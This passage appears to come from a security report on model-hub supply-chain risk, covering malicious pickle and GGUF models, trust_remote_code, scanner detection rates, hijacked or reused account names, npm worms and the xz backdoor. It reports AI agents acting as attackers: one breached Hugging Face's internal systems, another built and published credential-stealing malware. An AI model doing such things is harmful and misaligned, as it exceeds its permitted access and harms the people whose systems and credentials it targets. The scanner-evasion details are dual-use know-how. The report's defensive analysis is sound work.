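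That does not necessarily mean hidden code spreads from one model to the next. Training software normally writes a new weight file when it saves a fine-tune, so the new model can have the same risky format without any of the old file's code. Of the 24 models derived from lxyuan's classifier, only four had switched to safetensors. The rest kept the older format, and scanners hadn't checked most of them. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a base model, only 57 had a base that was also flagged. According to the uploaders' own records, then, most flagged models didn't get their problem from a flagged parent.

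The last part of the study looked at how programs load these models. Nguyen and colleagues searched 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code, for recurring patterns. Most often, the program passed the model's name straight to a loading function or stored it in a variable first. Some programs checked a condition before loading, but only for purposes such as choosing which model to use or finding out whether a copy was already on disk. The researchers found no pattern that included a step to verify the file's hash or origin.

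They then checked whether the loading method would trigger the problem the scanner had flagged in the model, and found that it would in 553 places. Of these, 533 involved code that runs on loading. The function offered no protection in 272 of them, and in the other 261 the programmer had left out a safety option or turned it off. In 48 places the program also set trust_remote_code to true.

The researchers did not run any of these programs, so the results show possible exposure, not confirmed attacks. But the results suggest that if a popular model became malicious, most of the software that uses it would load it without a warning.

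### Are popular models safer?

Popular models may be safer because they have more users who might notice something wrong, and because a malicious model has to escape removal long enough to become popular. But popular models are also more attractive to attackers, and Siddiq and colleagues suggest that high download counts may lead people to overlook warnings or switch off protections.

The scans counted malicious models but did not compare popular models with obscure ones, so they do little to show whether popular ones are safer. The closest thing to a direct test is *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024), whose main sample was the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories. The researchers also loaded 12,973 model files and recorded what each one did. Their tool flagged 86 files, of which 14 were malicious and 72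 were false alarms. Nine of the 14 used the same code to open a backdoor, and the other five did minor things such as opening a web browser.

The paper's methods section doesn't specify where the 12,973 files came from, so it's unclear whether all 14 came from the most downloaded repositories. If they did, popularity was poor protection, but the paper has no comparison group of unpopular models. The researchers justify the size of their main sample with a confidence level and margin of error, which apply to random samples, but they took that sample from the top of a download ranking.

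### Risk per repository and risk per download

The rates in the table above give the chance that a repository picked at random is malicious. People don't pick models at random, and downloads are concentrated on a small part of the hub.

Judging by the counts above, downloads are concentrated in a few models. The Qwen3.5 model that lost 1.7 million downloads, or 8.6% of its total, must have had about 20 million before the loss. By contrast, the 419 derivatives of flagged models had 22,963 downloads between them, and over half of those went to the 24 based on lxyuan's classifier.

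*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which ranks developers by their share of downloads, found that models from before 2023 get a disproportionate number of them, which makes downloads more concentrated. To measure current use, it counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

The two kinds of risk are related by a simple formula:

risk per download = risk per repository × (average downloads of a malicious repository ÷ average downloads of all repositories)

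Düzgün's five malicious models averaged 486 downloads. If the average GGUF repository had, hypothetically, ten times as many, the risk per download would be a tenth of the risk per repository, or about one in 450,000. Someone who downloads the same models as most people would then face less risk than the scan's per-repository figure suggests.

One successful attack can reverse this. Adding the fake privacy filter to Düzgün's five models increases the number of malicious repositories from five to six, but increases their total downloads from 2,428 to about 246,000. Even if 99% of the filter's downloads were fake, it would have as many real ones as the other five combined.

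Risk per download differs from risk per person because one download doesn't always mean one user. Automated requests inflate download counts, but *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that the counts can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and run it for many users. The report still finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other available usage data, so they are a reasonable guide to broad trends but less reliable for judging a single repository.

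### What a high download count does to the odds

A trust signal's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it appears on malicious models divided by the rate at which it appears on harmless ones. Multiplying the odds that a model is malicious before seeing the signal by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. The signal is therefore reassuring if the ratio is below 1 and a warning if it is above 1.

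Düzgün's figure of five in 226,310, about one in 45,000, can serve as the starting risk for a GGUF repository. Suppose that 10% of harmless repositories pass a threshold of, say, 10,000 downloads. If only 5% of malicious ones pass it, the likelihood ratio is 5% ÷ 10%, or 0.5, and a model that passes is half as risky as the starting estimate. If attackers inflate their download counts so that 50% of malicious repositories pass, the ratio is 5, and a model that passes is five times as risky.

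| | Little inflation | Heavy inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless repositories that pass | 10% | 10% |
| Malicious repositories that pass | 5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio for passing | 0.5 | 5 |
| Risk if a repository passes | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Risk if it doesn't pass | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 81,000 |

If attackers heavily inflate download counts, a model with few downloads is the safer choice. Even if they inflate counts only a little, a low count is barely a warning, because most harmless models have low counts too.

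The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the starting risk. If the starting risk is Ali and Case's rate of one in 2,600, a model that passes would have a risk of about one in 5,000 with little inflation and about one in 500 with heavy inflation.

All of these pass rates are invented. To replace them with real ones, someone would need the download counts of confirmed malicious repositories, including those Hugging Face has removed, and of a random sample of harmless ones. Both groups would have to be counted at the same age, because a malicious model that lasts two days can't fairly be compared with a harmless one that has collected downloads for two years. The counts should also be those visitors saw at the time, before any later correction.

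Published cases don't show how many downloads malicious models typically get, because researchers and reporters are more likely to write about an attack when it gets many downloads. Ali and Case found one malicious model that had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, and the fake privacy filter had 244,000 in under 18 hours. Hugging Face could work out what share of malicious models reach a given download count by matching its download logs to its record of what it has removed.

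## How far can an uploader's name and record be trusted?

Popularity is weak evidence about a single repository, so a careful person may look at the uploader instead. A model from a well-known lab's account is usually safer than one from an unknown account, and a record of good work is harder to fake than a download count.

An attacker can still exploit a good reputation by earning it through honest work and then abusing it, stealing the account of someone who has it, or using a name that people already trust. All three have happened with software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install and build on. Package registries are the best guide to what could happen on a model hub because they are older and researchers have documented the attacks on them in more detail.

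### An earned reputation: the xz backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help in the 2000s, and was still looking after the project as an unpaid hobby when a contributor called Jia Tan turned up. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, used public emails and code changes to reconstruct how Jia Tan took over:

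| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts one of Jia Tan's changes into the code |
| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin describes Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the code directly |
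| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's website to a service they control |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides a backdoor in the code and releases version 5.6.0 |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, discovers the backdoor and alerts Linux distributors |

Collin had little reason to be suspicious. Jia Tan's early patches look harmless even in hindsight, and the pressure to hand over control seemed to come from other people. When Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems, Ens sympathised and suggested passing part of the project to someone else. Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more power, because many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches.

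The attack therefore combined a genuine record with fake support. Anyone who searched for Jia Tan would have found months of competent work, though the lack of any results for Kumar or Ens might have been a warning.

This was a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, and it let the attacker run any command on certain Linux servers without logging in. Jia Tan concealed the code in binary test files, which nobody was likely to review closely. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source code. When the backdoor caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory, Jia Tan published a misleading fix, then a day later released a new version of the backdoor that stopped the errors.

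Andres Freund found the backdoor in xz Utils 33 days after the first infected release, when it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions. Jia Tan, the contributor who planted it, had spent 14 months earning the right to change the code, then held that right for almost another 14 before abusing it. Such a record takes a lot of work to build, but it showed only that the contributor was capable and patient.

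No similar case seems to have come to light on a model hub, but an attacker would find it easier to start there. Jia Tan needed Collin to hand over an existing project, whereas anyone can open a Hugging Face account and spend a year building a following, for example by publishing accurate quantised copies of new models. Reviewers would also have less information. According to the xz documentation, many of the test files had no better source code than the files themselves, and the same is true of a model's weights.

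### Stolen accounts on npm

An attacker can exploit a trusted record without building one by taking over an established account. On 8 September 2025 an attacker took over the account of Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most widely used packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and published malicious versions of 18 packages. They included chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which helps programmers trace faults. Junon had fallen for an email that imitated npm's support address, according to CyberInsider. SiliconANGLE's *Massive npm hack poisons 18 packages with billions of downloads* (2025) puts the packages' combined downloads at more than 2.6 billion a week.

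The security company Aikido detected the attack at 13:16 UTC, probably within minutes of its start. The exact delay is uncertain because the Security Alliance put the start later, at around 13:30. Many of the malicious versions were gone from npm in under an hour, according to Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack*.

The malware was meant to steal cryptocurrency, but it stole almost none. A reader's comment in *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025) quotes the Security Alliance's same-day estimate of about five cents in ether and another $20. The final total may have been higher because the estimate was made so early.

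Time partly explains the gap between billions of downloads and $20. At 2.6 billion downloads a week, one hour accounts for about 15 million. That figure overstates the exposure, because many projects specify an older version rather than fetching the newest. The kind of malware also matters, since a program that steals passwords or opens remote access could have done lasting damage in the same hour.

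On 31 March 2026, researchers identified malicious versions of axios that installed a remote-access program. Axios is a package for sending web requests, with over 70 million weekly downloads. Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has since linked the same group to the takeover of the chalk and debug packages. Anyone who checked the maintainers' names before installing any of these packages would have found nothing wrong, because the names were those of the real maintainers.

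### ChainDrop, the largest package takeover of 2026

The largest comparable attack of 2026 appears to be ChainDrop, which began on 4 August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. They used the account to publish a worm, malware that spreads by itself.

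The worm ran as soon as someone installed an infected package. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that it searched the computer for cloud keys, passwords and npm tokens (credentials that let a program publish packages without a person logging in). If it found an npm token, it added itself to the other packages that token could publish and released new versions of them. A maintainer whose computer was infected could therefore spread the worm to the users of their packages.

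Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions released in under four hours, the first at 09:35 UTC. The packages had over 450 million weekly downloads in total. The worm infected about 25 times as many packages as the chalk and debug attack, but they had only around a sixth of the downloads.

Other counts differ. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* gives 1.3 billion monthly downloads, but only for packages that the keyv maintainer co-owned, while Muncaster's two billion covers the whole campaign. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports that Aikido found 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions. The totals are uncertain, but nobody disputes that the worm spread between publishers. Microsoft found it in packages from several unrelated publishers, and Muncaster lists Deliveroo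 and Qlik among the companies whose packages it infected.

ChainDrop also got past provenance records, a stronger check than the maintainer's name. The attackers put their files into keyv's real source repository and triggered its normal release process, so the malicious versions came with valid records. Those records correctly identified the repository and the build system but could not show that an intruder had changed the source.

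### Could the same thing happen to a lab's account?

Hugging Face uploaders also use access tokens to publish from a program, and the site's command-line tool saves the token in a file on the user's computer. According to SANS, ChainDrop searched disks for bearer tokens in general, which include Hugging Face's. It had no known ability to publish models, but a thief with a lab's write token could replace the lab's files under the lab's name.

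Some users have apparently already lost control of their accounts, as in the game-cheat campaign, but those accounts weren't well known and their pages didn't offer a doctored model. No public case seems to involve a malicious model uploaded from a major lab's account.

Attackers have also broken into Hugging Face itself. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), from the news site Axios, reports that an autonomous AI agent system got into part of the company's production environment in July 2026. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the system that processes datasets and gained access to internal databases and service credentials. There is no sign that it altered public models, but the breach shows that even an uploader with a perfectly protected account depends on the hub's security.

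### Borrowed names

Imitating an uploader's name is easier than stealing their account because the attacker doesn't have to deceive the owner. On package registries, the usual method is typosquatting, where the attacker registers a name similar to a popular one and waits for someone to mistype or misread it. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* notes that attackers have spread malware this way on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, and describes similar impostor organisations on Hugging Face. The Open-OSS account that posed as OpenAI is a more recent example.

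Package registries have another weakness, called dependency confusion. A company's software may refer to a private package by name. If that package is missing from a programmer's machine and a stranger has published one with the same name, the installer may fetch the stranger's version.

Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes the same problem for models. The Transformers function that loads a model accepts either a folder on the user's computer or an address on Hugging Face, and either can be written as checkpoints/some-model. If the folder doesn't exist, the function looks for a Hugging Face account called "checkpoints". Many developers save models in a folder with that name, then share their code without the models.

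Checkmarx found that anyone could register the account name "checkpoints", so it claimed the name to keep attackers out. It found the name in a Fortune 500 company's sample code, which had trust_remote_code switched on, so a malicious model uploaded to that account could have run code on the machine of anyone who tried the sample. The company fixed the problem within a day. Other users had already taken similar names, such as "output", "tmp" and "pretrained". Checkmarx saw no malicious activity from those accounts but couldn't tell why their owners wanted the names.

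A developer can prevent this by writing ./checkpoints/some-model, which can only mean a local folder, or by setting local_files_only to true. An uploader's reputation doesn't help here because the person running the code doesn't know an uploader is involved.

### How an abandoned name can lead to a stranger's model

An uploader's name can also be genuine when a developer writes it into a program, then belong to someone else a year later. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how this happens on Hugging Face.

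When someone deletes an account, its namespace becomes available again. Suppose a company called DentalAI publishes a model at DentalAI/toothfAIry and later deletes its account. Programs that load the model stop working, because Hugging Face returns a "not found" error. An attacker can then register DentalAI and upload a malicious model to a new repository called toothfAIry. The programs start working again, but they now load the attacker's model.

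A hijacked account name is harder to notice if the company moved its models before deleting the account. Suppose Dentalligence buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own namespace. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If DentalAI then deletes its old account, an attacker can register the name and put a malicious model at the old address. That model takes priority over the redirect, so the programs switch to it without ever failing.

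Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two commercial services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models:

- **Google's Vertex AI** still listed several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running the model, which had limited permissions.
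- **Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry** had the same problem. There the researchers gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, the service that runs the model, which gave them a first foothold in that customer's Azure environment.

The researchers removed the malicious code after each test. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, and thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names an attacker could register, including some well-known projects with many stars.

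Vertex AI displayed a green check mark beside each of these models. The mark meant that Google had verified that the model could be deployed, but a customer could easily have thought it meant that Google had checked the model's origin.

After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocking them from deployment. An attacker may still be able to evade this by registering a deleted name before the next scan, because the model would then have an author again. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that anyone who loads models by name alone was still at risk.

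Developers can protect themselves by specifying a revision as well as a name. The attacker can copy the name DentalAI/toothfAIry but can't produce different files with the original revision's hash, so the program will fail to load the model instead of loading the attacker's version. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping checked copies of important models in storage the developer controls.

A person who visited the attacker's page might well notice something odd, such as the lack of likes on the replacement model the researchers made for Vertex AI. But a program that loads a model by name doesn't check likes, account age or anything else on the page.

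### What a verified badge certifies

Hugging Face puts a "Verified" badge on some organisations' pages to show it accepts that the account belongs to the organisation named. The badge applies to the account and doesn't mean that anyone at Hugging Face has examined the models. It looks the same whether the latest upload is a carefully tested release or an intern's experiment.

Two other labels on an organisation's page are easy to mistake for verification. The account's creator picks the organisation's type, such as "company" or "university", from a list. A label such as "Enterprise" shows only that the organisation has a paid plan.

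Only Hugging Face can grant an organisation the Verified badge. Websites that verify organisations usually ask for proof that the applicant controls the organisation's web domain, such as an email address at that domain. It is unclear how much more Hugging Face requires. Proof of a domain would stop a stranger from getting a badge as OpenAI, but it wouldn't show that the organisation is honest or competent. A scammer can buy a domain for an invented company and prove control of it.

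The badge is therefore mainly useful against impersonation. It would have helped a visitor who wondered whether Open-OSS was OpenAI. It doesn't help when a verified account is stolen, because the thief gets the badge too. A missing badge is weak evidence of danger, since the badge is for organisations and many fine-tunes and quantised copies come from individuals.

### How cheap a new account is

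An attacker who doesn't need a good reputation can just open an account. On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a small campaign on Hugging Face that an AI agent had apparently run by itself (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

A new Hugging Face account, hfusr5488184, published what looked like a fine-tune of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The repository contained a program that stole credentials and uploaded them to another Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after publication, the AI agent that had made the program tested it on its own machine. The stolen data included the agent's API key and database password, and identified the agent as ARTEX, a system for attacking computers, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

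The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to learn how Hugging Face's software loads certain files. Five hours after the first model, it published a second, supposedly based on a model from the French lab Mistral. The second had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. By then the account had a new name, akashdutta1030, which looked much more like a real person's.

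Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else, so there is no known victim. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

The campaign failed, but it took only one account, a few hours and whatever the agent's use of GPT-5.4 cost. A human attacker would have had to spend the day writing and testing the files. Losing an account matters very little to an attacker who uses a program, because the program can open another and try again. The change of name also shows how easily an uploader can shed a bad record. The account kept the same internal ID, so Hugging Face could connect the two names, but a visitor who remembered a warning about hfusr5488184 wouldn't have recognised akashdutta1030.

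Some attackers use several identities at once. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) linked a malicious npm package to a group of public personas. The package's operator used Hugging Face to distribute malware and to store stolen data in private datasets.

### Why an established name still counts

These cases make reputation look less reliable than it is, because the thousands of ordinary releases from established accounts go unreported. There are also good reasons to expect those accounts to be safer.

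An established uploader has more to lose. Suppose an uploader could gain G by publishing something malicious, would lose a reputation worth V if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. If we ignore legal penalties, the attack is worthwhile only when

G > p × V

A large AI company has an enormous amount to lose if it is caught uploading malicious weights, because its customers and business partners would leave. It would make no sense to risk that for a few stolen passwords. An AI agent that opened its account this morning has close to nothing to lose, so almost any gain is worth the risk.

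The same formula shows when reputation offers no protection. A thief who takes over an account risks the owner's reputation, not their own, so V drops out. The same is true of an impostor who uses someone else's name. Jia Tan risked losing more than two years of work, but stood to gain access to a vast number of servers. A state intelligence agency might make the same calculation about an AI model that banks or governments use.

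Established uploaders are also more likely to get caught, because more people watch them. The package attacks support this:

| Attack | Reach | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, 2025 | 2.6 billion downloads a week | Minutes |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | At least 450 million downloads a week | Hours |
| xz, 2024 | Test versions of major Linux distributions | 33 days |
| MALFEX, 2023–2026 | 40,000 downloads in total | Up to three years |

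MALFEX is a malware campaign that uses eight obscure npm packages. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports that the attackers have been publishing them since August 2023. The packages got 40,000 downloads in three years, fewer than chalk and the other 17 packages got in ten seconds.

Four attacks are too few to establish a rule, and the table can't include undiscovered attacks on popular packages. The type of attack also matters, because security companies' automated scanners quickly spot malware like that in the chalk takeover, whereas Jia Tan designed the xz backdoor to get past reviewers.

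People can benefit from this scrutiny by waiting. Anyone who waited a week to install new package versions would have avoided the malicious versions of chalk, because npm removed them quickly. Waiting should also help with models from well-known accounts, because if a stolen account uploaded ordinary malware, someone would probably notice within days. It helps much less with files from an obscure uploader that nobody is examining, and a week would not have been long enough for xz.

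### Does an account's age predict anything?

Many people reasonably guess that an old account is safer than a new one, but attacks have come from both. The ARTEX account was new, while the game-cheat campaign used new accounts on GitHub and older ones on Hugging Face. MALFEX had been going for three years, and the accounts used in the chalk and keyv attacks belonged to long-standing maintainers.

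Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the ages of accounts that upload malicious models to a hub and those that upload harmless ones. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much an account's age matters. A list of malicious accounts isn't enough, because many harmless models also come from new accounts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of malicious models and 30% of harmless ones come from accounts less than a month old. The likelihood ratio for a new account is then 90% ÷ 30%, or 3, and for an older account it is 10% ÷ 70%, or about one seventh. If the starting risk is one in 45,000, as in Düzgün's scan of GGUF repositories, a model from a new account has a risk of about one in 15,000 and a model from an older account about one in 315,000. Account age would then be a useful signal, although nearly all models from new accounts would still be harmless.

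Account age would become a weaker signal if many people relied on it. An attacker can register a hundred accounts today and wait a year to use them, which takes little effort. Hijacking a neglected account is quicker.

A malicious upload is much stronger evidence against an account than a clean history is in its favor, because every attacker's history looks clean until someone catches them. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*, the security company Acronis found 575 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for AI agents. Only 13 accounts had published them, so if one upload from an account turns out to be malicious, everything else from it deserves suspicion.

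### Which facts are costly to fake?

An uploader's page mixes facts that anyone can produce in minutes with a few that take real effort:

| Fact about the uploader | Easiest way to fake it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar-looking name | Register a similar or abandoned one | Almost nothing |
| A long list of uploads | Have a program publish them | Very little |
| An old account | Wait, or hijack a neglected one | Time, or one successful theft |
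| A verified badge | Deceive Hugging Face, or steal an account that has one | Moderate |
| A link from the organisation's own website | Break into the website | High for a well-run organisation |
| Years of work that other people have checked | Do the work | Years |

The link from the organisation's website is probably the most useful of these, because it is hard to fake and takes a minute to check. Someone who wants an OpenAI model can start from OpenAI's site and follow its link to Hugging Face. The link has to start on OpenAI's site, because anyone can link to OpenAI, as the fake privacy filter's page did.

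Stealing an account is a faster way to get a trusted record than building one. Jia Tan needed more than two years to build a trusted record, whereas the attacker who took over chalk got one with a convincing email. A link from the owner's real website will still lead to the stolen account, because the account's address hasn't changed.

The best protection against a stolen account is therefore a record that the thief can't change from inside the account, such as a hash of each release published on the lab's own website. An attacker would then have to break into both the website and the hub account to pass off a different file. A signature made with a key that the lab keeps elsewhere has the same advantage.

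Small uploaders rarely have a badge or a well-known website. If someone publishes quantised copies under a pseudonym, the most convincing evidence in their favour is a long record of files that other people have compared with the originals. But that record covers only the files they checked, and the next upload could be different.

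## What can checks on the files themselves catch?

An uploader's good record doesn't guarantee that their next model is safe, but anyone can examine the files. A check on a file gives the same result whether a real lab, an impostor or a thief controls the account.

File checks are best at finding code that runs when a model loads. They are much less useful against a model that loads normally and then gives its user misleading output, as several attacks in 2026 showed.

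### How a pickle file runs code

Opening a pickle file can run code written by the file's maker. Pickle can save almost any Python object, and some objects can't be rebuilt from data alone, so Python lets an object specify a function to rebuild it and the arguments to call that function with. Loading the file calls the function, and pickle doesn't check that it has anything to do with rebuilding an object.

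Ali and Case found that the weight file in the fake Qwen2 repository, which had 108 downloads, was only 10.2 kilobytes, although a real model of that kind would need about 300 megabytes. The file contained a single function call, which opened a reverse shell.

A loader can guard against malicious files by allowing only approved functions, but a complete list is hard to write. PickleBall, a research tool, builds a list for each software library by analysing the library's source code. In a test by Ali and Case, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 51 of 252 harmless ones.

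Safetensors avoids the problem because the format can't represent a function call. Düzgün points out that its loader also rejects a file unless the blocks of numbers listed in the header fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

A safer format still depends on the software that reads it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Keras that researchers disclosed in early 2025. A malicious file in Keras's newer, supposedly safe format could run code even when loaded with "safe mode" on.

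### Custom code and trust_remote_code

The trust_remote_code setting, which lets a loading library run Python files from a model's repository, is off by default. If a model needs its own code, the library stops with an error message that includes a link to the code and instructions for turning the setting on. The setting only requires the user's consent and doesn't limit what the code can do.

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with custom loading code on five hubs:

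| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | About 36,700 | 2.1 million |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | About 6,200 | 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | About 3,200 | 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

On the three large hubs, the researchers counted a repository if it had a "custom code" tag or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. OpenMMLab has its own loading library, so they counted every repository there.

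Fewer than one in 50 models on Hugging Face has custom code, so most people can leave the setting off most of the time. But the exceptions include some of the best-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so people can easily get used to turning it on.

Siddiq and colleagues then ran several code-checking tools on the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. The tools produced many warnings, mostly about untidy programming. One tool, which looks for known malware patterns, found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of those matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. The study found plenty of careless code but no clear evidence of hidden malware.

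They also ran four widely used model scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses, and got no warnings about any of the code that runs on loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly examine saved model files and largely ignore Python source code. A model can therefore pass a scan even though nobody has checked the code that trust_remote_code would run.

Many developers misunderstand the setting. In 612 online discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found people who thought it only let the library read a model's metadata, and others who confused it with choosing a revision.

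### Flaws that bypassed the setting in 2026

Leaving trust_remote_code off protects a user only if the library enforces that setting. In 2026 researchers disclosed several flaws that let a model run code even with it off.

The most serious was CVE-2026-4372, in Transformers. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a software flaw.) Underhill (2026) explains in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* that Transformers copied values from a model's config.json file into its internal settings, including some that no outside file should control. One of those settings could point to a different Hugging Face repository, and Transformers would then download and run Python code from it without warning the user.

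The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that had an optional package called kernels, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, about six months after the first affected version. People had downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times, but many of those downloads would have been to machines without kernels.

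The public record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Anyone who updated promptly in March was safe from the problem before most people could have known about it. The record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, a broader range than Pluto Security's.

Another, simpler flaw in Transformers could let an attacker give their own model permission to run code. The library's code for LightGlue, an image-matching model, read trust_remote_code from the model's own configuration file, according to *PYSEC-2026-2290*, an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws.

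Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video models, had a group of related flaws. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced them all to the same mistake. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so any code that the check missed but the loader found would run without permission. In one case, the loader accepted a file name that the check overlooked. In another, loading a model from a folder on the user's disk skipped the check.

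One of the Diffusers flaws, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. The library requested the configuration about 0.3 seconds before the other files, taking the newest revision each time. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could add code after the check. The gap was so short that the attack would almost never work against a specific person, but someone who controlled a popular repository could add and remove the code repeatedly and compromise a small share of its users.

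Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026. Neither these flaws nor the two in Transformers required a pickle file, so an attacker could have exploited them through a repository whose weights were all in safetensors format.

### What Hugging Face scans for

Siddiq and colleagues found that Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning, as of October 2025. It scans each upload with several tools:

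| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware |
| VirusTotal | Known malware |
| PickleScan | Dangerous functions that a pickle file would call |
| Protect AI's scanner | Risky features in a range of model formats |
| JFrog's scanner | Malicious code in model files |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and keys that the uploader published by accident |

TruffleHog mainly protects uploaders. The others protect people who download models, but they mostly work by matching files against rules or known examples, so they usually can't detect a type of attack until somebody has discovered it. After the Keras flaw became public, Protect AI added a rule for it, but Digregorio and colleagues report that weeks later other scanners on the hub still missed files that used the flaw.

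### How often scanners are right

Ali and Case compared seven tools on PickleBall's set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. They also tested most of the tools on the 41 malicious models that their own tool, ModelShield, had found on Hugging Face.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Hugging Face models caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 | 23 |
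| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | Reads the file | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading | 84 | 51 | Not reported |
| DynaHug | Runs the model | 84 | 252 | Could analyse only 5 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 | 41 |

The last column is biased in ModelShield's favor because the 41 models are the ones it found. The column is more useful for judging the other tools. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 94% of the malicious files in the older test set but only 56% of the 41 new models.

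That difference greatly affects how much a clean scan lowers the risk. Suppose the starting risk is one in 2,600, the rate at which ModelShield found malicious models among new uploads, and that PickleScan flags 6% of harmless models, as it did in this test. If PickleScan catches 94% of malicious models, a model that passes has a risk of about one in 41,000. If it catches only 56%, the risk is about one in 5,500, roughly half the starting risk.

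A PickleScan warning is also far from proof that a model is malicious. Even with the higher detection rate, the chance would be about one in 180.

ModelShield missed 37 files, but most of them were harmless or broken. Twenty-three ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another four failed because of their own errors or missing parts. The rest included five that needed software the test machine didn't have, and ModelShield caught all five after the researchers installed it.

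Digregorio and colleagues take a stricter approach with their tool, RE-MOAT, which lists what a model should normally do while it loads, trains or answers, and flags anything else as suspicious. They tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from PickleBall's set, and report no misses and no false alarms. But they count only behaviour that aims to compromise the computer, so a file that just prints a message wouldn't necessarily count as a miss, which makes the result hard to compare directly with ModelShield's.

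Different methods missed different kinds of file. Tools that read files had the most trouble with compressed files and old or unusual packaging. ModelShield missed Windows programs and models that crashed the loading software. Running a model can reveal only what it does during the test.

Running models is slower, but still fast enough for a hub. ModelShield takes about 18 seconds per model on average, so one copy could test roughly 4,900 models a day, not counting download time. That is more than Hugging Face was receiving on an average day in 2026. However, ModelShield only accepts files up to 5 gigabytes, which rules out many large language models.

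### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 got past Hugging Face's scanners because loading them did no harm. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and all five were described as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests.

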